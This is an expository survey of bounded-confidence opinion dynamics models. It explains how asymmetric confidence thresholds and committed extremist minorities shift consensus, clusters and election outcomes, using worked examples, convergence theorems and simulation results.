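# Extremist minorities and asymmetric confidence in opinion dynamics: effects on consensus and on votes

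## How bounded-confidence models work

Bounded-confidence models are mathematical models of how opinions change as people influence one another. Each simulated person, or agent, has an opinion represented by a number, usually between 0 and 1. In a political setting, 0 can stand for the far left and 1 for the far right. Each agent repeatedly averages its opinion with those of other agents, ignoring any that are too far from its own. Two groups published the standard versions around 2000: the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause in Germany, and Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their co-workers in France.

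Bounded-confidence models belong to opinion dynamics, which Starnini, Baumann and colleagues define in *Opinion dynamics* (2026) as the study of how individual beliefs and collective public opinion evolve. The modeller writes a rule for one agent, applies it to hundreds or thousands of agents, and computes the opinions they end up with. If a simple rule splits the simulated population into two camps, that rule is sufficient to produce such a split, though real populations may split for other reasons. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause consider groups ranging from a panel of experts whom the UN asks to merge their estimates of world population to an entire society.

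Agents in these models compromise by averaging their opinions, so a value between two opinions must also be a meaningful opinion. Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) gives prices, tax rates and forecasts as examples. People often treat the political spectrum in the same way. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of European parliaments, where a deputy's seat represented a position between left and right.

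### Averaging, and Abelson's question

The simplest model of this family has no threshold at all. It goes back to the 1950s and usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published his version in 1974. Each agent i gives every agent j (itself included) a fixed weight a_ij. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. In every round each agent moves to its weighted average:

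x_i(t+1) = a_i1·x_1(t) + a_i2·x_2(t) + … + a_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of agent i in round t. An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so the range of opinions cannot widen. It shrinks to a single point if any two agents always both give some weight to at least one common agent. Hegselmann and Krause show that much weaker links are enough as long as influence from a common source eventually reaches everyone. Opinions can stay divided only if the population splits into groups that do not influence each other.

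That result was awkward because real communities do stay divided. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, who had found that a very broad class of models led to agreement, asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", meaning the two-humped distribution of opinion that field studies of local conflicts had reported. Abelson proved that making influence weaker between people who disagree more only delays consensus.

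Researchers have since proposed several answers. In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, agents always keep some attachment to their initial opinion. In others, agents who disagree strongly push each other's opinions further apart. Bounded confidence makes a smaller change. An agent ignores opinions beyond a threshold distance from its own, instead of only giving them less weight.

### The two standard rules

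In the Hegselmann-Krause model every agent looks at the whole population at once. Write ε for the confidence threshold, the largest difference of opinion at which an agent still takes another into account. Then:

x_i(t+1) = the plain average of all x_j(t) for which |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

Each agent includes its own opinion in the average, and all agents update simultaneously. This is DeGroot's averaging, except that the weights depend on the current opinions. The weight one agent gives another becomes zero when the other's opinion moves out of range and positive when it moves into range.

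In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model agents meet in random pairs. The version in Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001), runs as follows. Two agents with opinions x and x′ meet. If |x − x′| is at least the threshold d, nothing happens. If it is smaller, both move:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

The number μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets the size of the step. At 0.5 the two agents meet halfway. In the basic model μ mostly affects how long the process takes. Weisbuch and colleagues interpret the threshold in two ways. People may not discuss a matter with someone whose opinion is too far from their own, because of incomprehension, conflicting interests or social pressure. Or the threshold may measure how unsure people are of their own view, so that they ignore opinions outside their range of uncertainty.

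The Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant-Weisbuch rules rest on the same idea. According to Urbig, Lorenz and Herzberg (2008), in *Opinion Dynamics*, they differ in how many peers an agent meets at once. An agent meets everybody under the Hegselmann-Krause rule and a single partner under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule.

### One round by hand

Five agents, A to E, have opinions 0.06, 0.30, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.72, and the threshold is 0.25. In the first Hegselmann-Krause round, A is within 0.25 of only B, so A moves to their average, 0.18. C is within 0.25 of B, D and E, so C moves to the average of all four opinions, (0.30 + 0.48 + 0.70 + 0.72)/4 = 0.55. B, D and E update by the same rule.

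| Agent | Start | Agents it averages over in round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | A, B | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.30 | A, B, C | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.48 | B, C, D, E | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.70 | C, D, E | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| E | 0.72 | C, D, E | 0.63 | 0.61 |

At the start no two neighbours are more than 0.24 apart, so a chain of influence runs from A to E. The chain breaks in the first round. C moves right because it has two agents within range on its right and only one on its left, while A holds B back. B and C end the round 0.27 apart, too far to influence each other again, and no agent moves after the second round. Hegselmann and Krause report that an unbroken chain of two, three or four agents always ends in agreement, but this example shows that a chain of five may not.

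If the agents had kept their first-round weights, as in DeGroot's model, B and C would have continued to influence each other across the gap, and all five agents would have settled on 0.48. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) reports the same comparison with 100 agents and a threshold of 0.15. Starting from the same set of initial opinions, the agents reached consensus when the influence network was frozen at the start, but formed several separate clusters when the network changed with their opinions.

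They also found that the outcome depends heavily on how strict the cut-off is. When agents outside the threshold had a 0.001 chance of being counted anyway, the clusters slowly merged into one. Stable clusters returned when agents also occasionally replaced their opinion with a random one. The merging is a serious objection to the original answer to Abelson, because permanent division in the strict model depends partly on agents never counting distant opinions, and hardly anyone ignores such opinions without exception.

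### The baseline with equal thresholds

Researchers classify the outcome by how many large clusters remain when opinions stop moving. One cluster is called consensus, two polarisation, and three or more fragmentation. The two clusters need not be extreme to count as polarisation. Those in the table, at 0.23 and 0.61, qualify, although many political scientists would reserve the word for camps much further apart.

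Hegselmann and Krause's best-known runs used 625 agents with random starting opinions spread evenly over the scale. Three of these runs began from the same opinions and differed only in the threshold. The agents ended with 38 different opinions at a threshold of 0.01, split into two camps at 0.15, and all agreed at 0.25. Each run settled in fewer than 15 rounds. Hegselmann and Krause then raised the threshold from 0.01 to 0.40 in 40 steps, with 50 runs from new random opinions at each step. On average, as the threshold rose, the scattered opinions gave way to two growing peaks on either side of the centre, which a single central peak abruptly replaced at about 0.25.

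Very small thresholds preserve a variety of opinions and very large ones produce agreement, as one would expect. Intermediate thresholds can produce two camps, which is harder to explain because nothing in the rule favours that outcome.

Clustering starts at the ends of the scale. Suppose opinions are spread evenly along the scale and the threshold is 0.2. An agent at 0.5 has as many neighbours on its left as on its right, so it stays put. An agent at 0 has neighbours only on one side, up to 0.2, so it moves to their average, 0.1. An agent at 0.1 moves to 0.15. After one round, the agents who started between 0 and 0.2 are all between 0.1 and 0.2, twice as densely packed as before.

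This crowd now pulls on its other neighbours. An agent at 0.3 did not move in round one, but in round two the opinions within its reach are denser on its left, so it moves to 0.27. On the right, an agent at 0.7 moves to 0.73 for the same reason. As the ends move inward, they draw the agents between them and the centre outward. Hegselmann and Krause traced a run with 50 evenly spaced opinions and a threshold of 0.2, in which the disturbance reached the middle last and caused the largest jumps there. Opinions above 0.5 went up, those below went down, and the chain broke in the sixth round.

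If all agents have the same threshold, a gap wider than that threshold never closes, because agents on one side cannot influence agents on the other, directly or through intermediaries. A larger threshold prevents the split because the two groups come within range of each other, or of a common middle group, before the agents between them have moved away. In a run with 100 evenly spaced opinions and a threshold of 0.25, the four most central agents briefly drifted outward, then merged again in the centre.

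Clusters form in the pairwise model too, and there the mathematics is compact when the threshold is small. If ρ(x) is the density of agents at opinion x, then

dρ/dt = −(d³/2)·μ(1 − μ)·∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

At a local peak of the density, the second derivative is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the peak grows. In a valley the signs reverse and the density falls, so the process is the reverse of diffusion. Deffuant and colleagues also roughly estimate the number of final peaks. If peaks must be at least 2d apart and at least d from either end, about 1/(2d) of them fit on the line. A threshold of d = 0.2 gives 2.5, which means two peaks. When the threshold was above about 0.3, Weisbuch and colleagues saw a single cluster at the average of the initial opinions.

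The threshold at which consensus sets in depends on the details of the model. For the Hegselmann-Krause rule, Lorenz computed a value of about 0.19 by treating the population as a density over 1,001 opinion classes, while Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues, using 1,000 separate agents, found 0.23. Raising the threshold also doesn't always bring the population closer to consensus. Lorenz found a band of thresholds below the two-camp range where consensus returned, though only after a very long time (one run of the calculation took 21,431 rounds). In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) withdrew the 2002 picture of smooth transitions. For the same starting opinions, raising the threshold can destroy a consensus that a smaller threshold produced. So the three famous runs are typical cases, and a single pair of runs with slightly different thresholds is weak evidence of the threshold's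 effect.

### Unequal thresholds and extremists

With asymmetric confidence, an agent can be more open to opinions on one side of its own than on the other. Each agent has a left threshold ε_l and a right threshold ε_r, and averages the opinions that lie between ε_l below its own and ε_r above it. With ε_l = 0.10 and ε_r = 0.25, an agent at 0.50 averages all opinions from 0.40 to 0.75. One agent may then influence a neighbour without being influenced in return, which Hegselmann and Krause call a one-sided split. In one version of their model, all agents lean the same way whatever their opinions. In the other, left-wing agents listen more to the left and right-wing agents more to the right. Both differ from heterogeneous thresholds, the term Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024) use in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* when some agents are more open than others.

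The other change keeps the rule and adds a few unusual agents. A committed agent, also called stubborn, inflexible or a zealot, influences others but never changes its opinion. Modellers use committed agents to represent activists, charismatic leaders or the media. An extremist is an agent near one end of the scale with little or no openness to others. In Hegselmann (2014), *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, the radicals hold a fixed opinion close to one end, such as 0.9, and have a threshold of zero. A radical averages only with agents who already share its opinion, so it does not move. A moderate at 0.7 with a threshold of 0.25 still includes the radical's opinion in its average every round. Other modellers give their extremists a very small threshold instead of zero, so that they can move a little.

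### Mean, median and votes

Whether either change appears to move a population away from the centre can depend on the measure used. The mean opinion is the sum of all opinions divided by the number of agents. The median is the opinion of the middle agent when agents are ranked by opinion. The vote share requires a further assumption, a vote rule that turns each opinion into a ballot, for instance a vote for the nearer of two candidates.

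Suppose the five agents from the table vote between a candidate at 0 and another at 1. At the start, A, B and C vote left, and the left wins three to two. Two rounds later, C has crossed the middle and the right wins three to two. The median has risen from 0.48 to 0.61, but the mean has barely moved, from 0.452 to 0.455, and is still on the left.

Under the pairwise rule with equal thresholds, the mean cannot move, because the two agents in each encounter shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. The election result can still change. If C at 0.48 and D at 0.70 meet halfway, both move to 0.59 and the left loses a voter. Lorenz points out that under the Hegselmann-Krause rule the mean can move unless the starting opinions are symmetric around it. A small shift of the mean in one run of that model is therefore not evidence of asymmetric confidence or of extremists.

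Consensus makes the link between opinions and votes even more abrupt, because agents who share one opinion all vote alike. If the consensus moves from 0.48 to 0.52, a unanimous left-wing vote becomes a unanimous right-wing one, while a move from 0.60 to 0.80, five times as large, changes no votes.

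## What can be proved about unequal thresholds and committed minorities

Much of the effect of unequal thresholds follows directly from the averaging rule, and the first round can be worked out by hand. For later rounds, there are theorems about whether opinions settle, but far fewer about where they settle, which is what would matter in an election.

### The asymmetric rule and its first round

With a left threshold ε_l and a right threshold ε_r, the asymmetric Hegselmann-Krause rule is:

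x_i(t+1) = the plain average of all x_j(t) between x_i(t) − ε_l and x_i(t) + ε_r

The interval includes its endpoints. For now, every agent has the same two thresholds, and ε_r is the larger, so everyone is more open to opinions on their right. Swapping left and right gives the opposite case.

Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent far from both ends averages all opinions from ε_l below its own to ε_r above it. That average is the midpoint of the interval, so the agent moves right by (ε_r − ε_l)/2. If ε_l = 0.10 and ε_r = 0.25, it moves 0.075. Near the ends of the scale, part of the interval is empty, so the agent moves by a different amount.

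| Starting opinion x | Opinions the agent averages | Move in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| below ε_l | 0 to x + ε_r | (ε_r − x)/2 |
| from ε_l to 1 − ε_r | x − ε_l to x + ε_r | (ε_r − ε_l)/2 |
| above 1 − ε_r | x − ε_l to 1 | (1 − x − ε_l)/2 |

The move in the last row shrinks as x grows and reaches zero at x = 1 − ε_l, which is 0.90 here. An agent at 0.90 has a confidence range that extends right to 1.15, past the end of the scale at 1, so it has 0.10 of occupied scale on either side and does not move. Agents above 0.90 move left, and the one at 1 moves to 0.95.

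Averaged over the whole scale, the moves raise the population's mean by (ε_r − ε_l)/2 × (1 − (ε_l + ε_r)/2), or about 0.062 in this example. If everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates at 0 and 1, the candidates are tied at the start. After one round, everyone who started above 0.425 is on the right half of the scale, so the right-wing candidate has 57.5% of the vote.

Agents also bunch up at both ends. The quarter of the population that started above 0.75 now lies between 0.825 and 0.95, while the tenth that started below 0.10 lies between 0.125 and 0.175. Both groups are twice as dense as before, and the upper group is two and a half times as large as the lower one. From the second round on, opinions no longer fill the scale evenly and these formulas stop applying, so researchers turn to simulations, the subject of the next section. In the simulations that Bernardo and colleagues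 review, the final average tends to move toward the larger threshold, but they regard a formal analysis of how the outcome depends on the thresholds as an open problem.

Unequal thresholds cause this drift only while agents within reach of one another still disagree, because agents who all hold opinion 0.7 average to 0.7 whatever their thresholds. Averaging also cannot widen the range of opinions, so nobody can end up beyond the most extreme initial opinion. In the limiting case ε_l = 0, agents ignore everyone to their left and can only move right. If they reach consensus, it is at the highest initial opinion.

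### One-sided splits

Whether a population ends in one cluster or several depends on the gaps between neighbouring opinions. A one-sided split is a gap wider than ε_l but no wider than ε_r, so only the agent on its left takes the other into account.

Such a gap can close again. Two agents start at 0.42 and 0.60, with a left threshold of 0.10 and a right threshold of 0.25 as before. The gap is 0.18, so the left agent moves to the average, 0.51, and the right agent stays at 0.60. The gap is now 0.09, which is within both thresholds, so both agents move to 0.555. They would have met at 0.51 if both thresholds had been 0.25, and would never have met if both had been 0.10. The larger right threshold makes the agreement possible, and the smaller left threshold shifts it to the right, because the right agent does not move in the first round.

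As with equal thresholds, a gap between neighbouring opinions never closes once it is wider than both thresholds. Bernardo and colleagues show that, when all agents share the same two thresholds, a population reaches consensus exactly when no gap between neighbours ever exceeds the larger threshold. This holds even if only one agent in each neighbouring pair is influenced by the other.

A one-sided split can also widen until it is permanent, though. Suppose the thresholds are still 0.10 to the left and 0.25 to the right, with four agents at 0.40, one at 0.60 and one at 0.84. The four take the agent at 0.60 into account but move only to 0.44, because they outnumber it. The agent at 0.60 ignores them, averages with the one at 0.84 and moves to 0.72. The gap between it and the four is now 0.28, which is wider than either threshold, so it will never close. If both thresholds had been 0.25, the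 agent at 0.60 would have listened to the four as well, and all six would have agreed on 0.49, slightly left of the centre, by the third round.

### When opinions settle

The usual proof that opinions converge requires mutual influence. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, state the standard lemma that opinions converge if agents always give some minimum weight to themselves and to anyone they listen to, and if, whenever one agent listens to another, the other listens back. The last condition fails in a one-sided split, where one agent still listens to another who no longer listens back.

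A different proof covers the case where all agents share the same ε_l and ε_r, both above zero. Bernardo and colleagues prove that the population then always reaches a fixed state in a finite number of rounds, either consensus or separate clusters. The proof relies on agents with common thresholds never overtaking one another. If ε_r is at least as large as ε_l, the leftmost agent that still listens to someone with a different opinion can only move right. If it listened to a neighbour on its left, that neighbour would also listen to it and would be the leftmost such agent instead. Within two rounds, more agents come to share its opinion, everyone within its reach agrees with it, or it has moved right by some minimum distance that depends on the thresholds and the number of agents. The movement must stop because a finite population can merge only a finite number of times and the opinion scale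 has finite length.

The proof also gives an upper limit on the time this takes. For 100 agents spread over the whole scale, with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25, the limit is 160,198 rounds, though simulated populations of this kind usually settle far sooner. If one of the thresholds is zero, opinions still converge, but they may never exactly reach their final values.

The population still settles in finite time when agents share the same right threshold but have different left thresholds, as long as every left threshold is above zero and none exceeds the right threshold. This is because any agent that another listens to on its left also listens back.

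Once both thresholds can differ from agent to agent, the result fails. Lorenz had conjectured in a doctoral thesis that such populations always converge, and the question stayed open for almost two decades. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, October 2026) gives a counterexample with six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds. Each agent has the same threshold to the left as to the right, but thresholds vary between agents. Two agents stand at 0 and 1 with thresholds of 0.001 and never move. Two narrow agents have thresholds of 0.25, and two wide agents have thresholds of 0.59. The right half of the population mirrors the left half throughout, so the table shows only the left.

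| Round | Narrow agent on the left | Wide agent on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 |

At first the left narrow agent has only the immobile agent at 0 within reach, and it halves its distance to 0 every round. The right narrow agent approaches 1 in the same way. By round 4 the right narrow agent is more than 0.59 from the left wide agent, which loses contact with it and falls back to 0.252. The left wide agent is then within reach of the left narrow agent and draws it towards the centre. Once the narrow agents have moved far enough in, each wide agent regains its contact across the centre, the left one returns to 0.400, and the cycle repeats.

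This cycle would not matter for elections, because three agents are on each side of the centre in every round and the mean stays at 0.5. But it rules out any general theorem that opinions in such populations eventually stop changing.

The cycle also doesn't depend on exact numbers. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, studied the variant in which the threshold belongs to the agent who exerts influence, so some people reach further than others. They built a population of 53 agents in five groups that approaches a cycle of 55 rounds, even if all the opinions and thresholds are changed by small enough amounts. According to a note to their earlier paper, *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph* (2026), the six-agent example also works for a range of nearby starting opinions. A population with random opinions and thresholds therefore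 has some chance of never settling, but nobody knows how large that chance is. The smallest possible example is also unknown. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026), in *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, proved that three agents or fewer always converge and that four can never cycle. Nobody knows whether five can cycle on a left-right scale.

The theorems about settling in finite time no longer apply when a population with common thresholds gains even one committed agent, whose thresholds are both zero, but weaker results hold. If there is one committed agent and everyone else has common thresholds, some agents (possibly none) gradually approach the committed opinion and the rest settle elsewhere. Bernardo and colleagues note that this also holds when the left and right thresholds are unequal. Bernard Chazelle and Chu Wang proved that opinions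 also converge with any number of committed agents if all the others share one threshold that is the same on both sides. Neither result covers unequal thresholds together with committed groups at both ends, and neither gives the number of agents each group wins over.

### A bias that moves a cluster after it has agreed

In all the common-threshold cases so far, drift ends when agents within reach of one another agree. Another mechanism is needed to explain a political party whose members already agree and then move further out together. Cannon, Bondurant and colleagues (2024) analysed one in *Shifting consensus in a biased compromise model*.

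Agents' opinions are whole numbers on an infinite line. Two agents who are two places apart meet in the middle, and agents further apart ignore each other. The model also has a bias of strength β, which makes agents who hold the same opinion push one another one place to the left, at a rate that grows with the number who hold it. The idea comes from group polarisation, the finding in social psychology that discussion among like-minded people tends to move them towards a more extreme position. The bias doesn't change the confidence threshold, which is the same on both sides.

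When bias is weak, a cluster moves as a block, and its speed can be derived from the rule. A cluster of mass m (the number of agents, in suitable units) at a single place moves left at rate βm. When half of it has reached the next place, each half pushes only its own members, and the rate falls to βm/2. The average over a whole step is 2βm/π, or about 0.64βm, so larger clusters move faster. For m = 1 and β = 0.1, the cluster moves one place in about 16 units of time. Cannon and colleagues computed a correction that slows the cluster more as β grows. With this correction, the cluster takes about 20 units to move one place for the same values.

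When β is below 2, a small irregularity in an even spread of opinions grows into a cluster, as in the ordinary model. From 2 upwards it no longer does, so agents keep moving left but form no clusters. Just below 2, Cannon and colleagues proved that drifting clusters exist as small bumps on an even background of other opinions, and that they travel at a speed of about 4 times the density of that background. For weak bias, they derived the speed but did not prove that a cluster holds together forever. Between these two cases, they found drifting clusters numerically.

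They also tried other kinds of bias. When the bias was in the compromise, so that one partner was more likely to give way, existing clusters stopped or never moved. When every agent moved left at random, regardless of the others' opinions, the cluster drifted at first but lost members along the way and slowly dispersed. Whether a group in agreement keeps moving thus depends quite strongly on how the modeller defines the bias. Because the opinion line has no ends, the model cannot show what happens to a party that reaches the edge of the political spectrum.

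### Two per cent against eight

Even without any such bias, committed minorities can move people who already agree. Suppose that 90% of a population are moderates who all start at 0.5, 8% are committed at 0, and 2% are committed at 1. Anyone can meet anyone. The moderates have the same starting opinion and the same pair of thresholds, so they move together, and a single number x describes their opinion.

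If their reach is unlimited, each round gives

x(t+1) = 0.90·x(t) + 0.08·0 + 0.02·1

The moderates move to 0.47, then 0.443, and settle at 0.2, the solution of x = 0.9x + 0.02. This equals the right-wing minority's share of all committed agents, 2 out of 10. The number of moderates affects only how long they take to settle.

If the moderates instead have a threshold of 0.5 on both sides, both minorities are just within reach in the first round, and the moderates again move to 0.47. The right-wing minority is then 0.53 away, beyond their threshold, so only the 8% still influence them. The moderates' opinion is multiplied by 0.90/0.98 each round, which halves it about every 8 rounds, and it converges to 0.

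Finally, if the left threshold falls to 0.4 and the right one stays at 0.5, moderates at 0.5 no longer take the 8% into account, and their average is (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.02)/0.92, or about 0.511. They move further from the 8% every round, so the 8% remain outside their threshold. Their distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of 0.90/0.92 every round, halving about every 32 rounds, so all the moderates converge to the position of the 2%, even though the other minority is four times as large.

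The same reasoning covers every pair of thresholds for moderates who start at 0.5.

| Thresholds of the moderates | Where they end |
|---|---|
| both below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε_l below 0.5, ε_r at least 0.5 | 1 |
| ε_l at least 0.5, ε_r below 0.8 | 0 |
| ε_l at least 0.5, ε_r at least 0.8 | 0.2 |

The figure of 0.8 is the distance between the moderates' resting point at 0.2 and the minority at 1. Moderates at 0.2 can keep listening to that minority only if their right threshold is at least this large. With both thresholds at 0.6, for example, they move left for four rounds to 0.397, stop listening to the minority and continue to 0.

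When only one minority is within reach, its size affects only how fast the moderates move. If the minority is 0.1% instead of 2%, the moderates still end at 1, but their distance from it takes about 620 rounds to halve. The thresholds determine which end they go to. Size matters to the destination only when both minorities stay within reach, and then the destination depends on the ratio of their sizes. The model has no tipping threshold, meaning a minimum size below which a minority fails. Such a threshold is central to the two-option models covered in a later section.

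If the moderates vote for the nearer of two candidates at 0 and 1, the election is decided after a single round. The left gets 98% of the vote when both thresholds are 0.5, but only 8% when the left threshold is 0.4, although the moderates have then moved by only 0.011.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The result is most sensitive to where the moderates are assumed to start. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, moderates who start at 0.5 or above end at 1. Those who start at 0.4 or below are within reach of only the left-wing minority and end at 0. Those who start in between are within reach of neither minority and stay where they are. The unequal thresholds therefore favor the right only if the moderates start close enough to it.

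It matters less that the moderates start in agreement. If they are instead spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, with the same thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, every moderate is within reach of every other, and the first round brings them close together whatever the minorities do. In that round, the quarter who started at 0.4 or below also listen to the left, and the half who started at 0.5 or above also listen to the right. The moderates' mean dips to 0.495 because the left-wing minority is larger. But no moderate is then within 0.4 of the left-wing minority, while most are still within 0.5 of the right-wing one. The mean is back above 0.5 a round later, and the moderates end at 1 as before. A somewhat larger left-wing minority could have won them over instead.

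A little random noise in the moderates' opinions does not reverse the outcome either. Suppose the noise scatters them slightly around 0.5 before the first round. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, the half who land just below 0.5 reach neither minority, and the other half reach only the right. The mean rises by 0.005, half as much as without noise. With both thresholds at 0.5, half the moderates reach only the left and half only the right, and the mean falls by 0.015. In both cases the mean moves in the same direction as without noise, but more slowly. This may not hold if the noise is large enough to carry many moderates below 0.4.

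The sharp cut-off is a stronger assumption, because real people rarely ignore a group completely. Suppose instead that the moderates give each left-wing extremist a small weight w, compared with a weight of 1 for anyone within reach. They then settle at 1/(1 + 4w) instead of 1. With w = 0.001 that is 0.996, which is almost no change. With w = 0.1 it is 0.71, which is still right-wing but much less extreme. At w = 0.25 the two minorities pull equally hard and the moderates stay at 0.5, and with any larger weight they move left. So the smaller minority wins if the moderates discount the larger one by more than its advantage in numbers, here four to one, even if they don't ignore it completely. The formula for the vote is the same if w stands for how often people meet, so moderates who meet left-wing extremists a tenth as often as their numbers suggest also end up at 0.71.

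The moderates start exactly 0.5 from each minority, so it also matters whether a difference equal to the threshold counts as within reach. It does under the Hegselmann-Krause rule but not under the pairwise Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, where moderates with a threshold of 0.5 on both sides would never move. Conclusions that depend on thresholds of exactly 0.5 are therefore worth little, and it is safer to read the table above as a list of regions than of points.

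Finally, the example assumes that every moderate meets each minority in proportion to its size, whatever the moderate thinks. Zheng and Porter (2026) dropped that assumption in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*. Their opinion scale runs from −1 to 1, and two media sources stay fixed at M and −M. In each step, the chosen agent has a 10% chance of contact with one of the sources, however far apart their opinions are, and is more likely to meet the source on its own side. In simulations, a large cluster drifted towards one source even though the two were equally strong.

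This happens because their rule pulls a tight cluster at opinion x, on average, towards M·tanh(2.5x). The function tanh is S-shaped, and tanh(z) is close to z when z is small. Near the centre the cluster's target is therefore about 2.5M·x, which is further out than x whenever M is above 0.4, so a cluster that leans slightly to one side moves further to that side. With the sources at 0.5 and −0.5, it settles at about 0.36 or −0.36, depending on which way it first leaned.

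## Simulations with unequal openness and no designated extremists

The drift formula covers only the first round. Starnini and colleagues note that researchers have studied the Hegselmann-Krause model mainly by simulation, whether the thresholds are equal or unequal. The modellers plant no extremists in the simulations in this section, yet some populations end up far from the centre.

### When everyone leans the same way

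Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 agents random starting opinions and the same pair of thresholds, with the larger threshold on the right. They set the left threshold at 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1 times the right one. For each ratio, they raised the right threshold from 0.01 to 0.40 in 40 steps, with 50 runs from new random opinions at each step, for a total of 10,000 runs across the five ratios. They did not simulate the mirror case, with the larger threshold on the left.

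When both thresholds are very small, many separate opinions survive, as they do with equal thresholds. When the thresholds are large enough, all five series end in consensus. The smaller the left threshold is relative to the right one, the further right this consensus lies.

Between these ranges the agents form camps. At a ratio of 0.9 the camps are about the same size and distance from the centre as in the ordinary model. At lower ratios one big camp forms near the right end of the scale. The smaller camps to its left are mostly still right of the centre, so if agents vote for the nearer candidate, the right wins easily even though the population is divided.

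In further runs, Hegselmann and Krause computed the final mean opinion for every pair of left and right thresholds up to 0.4, in steps of 0.02. With equal thresholds, the mean was about 0.5. With unequal thresholds, both the mean and the median moved towards the side with the larger threshold. The shift was extreme when the smaller threshold was close to zero and became milder as it increased.

This happens because agents at the right-hand edge have nobody further right to listen to, so they can only move left, and their left threshold limits how far. Suppose opinions start evenly spread and the right threshold is 0.40. If the left threshold is 0.36, the agent at 1 moves to 0.82 in the first round, while the agent at 0 moves to 0.20. By the third round everyone agrees on 0.52. If the left threshold is 0.04, the agent at 1 moves only to 0.98. The 40% of agents who started above 0.6 are now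 packed between 0.78 and 0.98, and hardly any of them listen to the agents below, who still listen to them. The population ends up agreeing on about 0.90. One-sided splits strengthen the effect, because the group above the gap no longer listens to anyone below it.

Under the same vote rule, both populations vote unanimously for the right, so the strength of the lean affects how extreme the population becomes more than who wins. The winner is less certain when the lean is weak, because the mean of the 625 random starting opinions varies by about 0.012 from run to run. That variation could move a consensus expected at 0.52 to the other side of the centre, but it is very unlikely to move one expected at 0.90 that far.

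### When each side listens to its own

In the other version of the model, left-wing agents listen more to the left and right-wing agents more to the right. Hegselmann and Krause call this a common phenomenon, though they cite no data for it. Every agent has a confidence range of the same total width ε, and its opinion x determines how much of that width lies on each side. The share on the right is

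β_r(x) = m·x + (1 − m)/2

and the remainder lies on the left. The number m, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bias. At m = 0 all agents divide their range evenly, and an agent at 0.5 does so whatever the value of m. For an agent at 0.6 with a total width of 0.4 and m = 0.5, the right-hand share is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The agent's right threshold is therefore 0.22 and its left threshold 0.18.

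In the first round, the bias pushes agents in the middle of the scale outward. Away from the ends, the drift formula gives a move of ε·m·(x − 0.5), so an agent's distance from the centre grows by a factor of 1 + ε·m. When ε·m = 0.2, for example, the agent at 0.6 moves to 0.62 and one at 0.4 moves to 0.38. At the ends, the bias weakens the inward movement that would otherwise bring the two sides together. With a total width of 0.6, the agent at 1 moves in by 0.15 if there is no bias, by 0.09 if m = 0.4, and not at all if m = 1.

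Hegselmann and Krause raised m from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04 for three total widths.

| Total width | No bias | Increasing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | many surviving opinions, slightly more of them towards the ends | two clear camps, which sit at 0 and 1 when m = 1 |
| 0.4 | two camps | larger camps, further apart |
| 0.6 | consensus | consensus until m is about 0.4, then two camps |

In the last row, consensus breaks down abruptly. Below the breaking point, agents take longer to agree but still do. In one run with 50 evenly spaced opinions and m = 0.5, the chain of influence broke permanently in the fourth round, leaving two camps.

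When all agents are more open to opinions on the same side, the consensus shifts towards that side but remains intact if the thresholds are large. If agents are instead more open to opinions on their own side, the consensus breaks up. This favours neither candidate, because the rule treats left and right alike. When the initial opinions are evenly spread, the camps are about equal in size, and the election depends on how many agents happened to start on each side.

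Hegselmann and Krause report that none of these results depends crucially on all agents updating at once, although extreme opinions survive slightly more often if agents update one at a time in random order. Limiting whom agents can meet has a much larger effect. In the first trials with small, overlapping neighbourhoods, the two-camp outcome disappeared.

### Mixing open-minded and closed-minded agents

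A population can also move to one side when no agent leans at all, if some agents are more open than others.

In an example with eleven agents under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, ten hold opinion 0.50 and one holds 0.20. Closed-minded agents have a confidence threshold of 0.10, and open-minded agents have a threshold of 0.35.

| Open-minded agents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| none | nobody moves |
| all eleven | everyone agrees on 0.47 after one round |
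| two of the ten at 0.50 | everyone agrees on 0.30 after 58 rounds |

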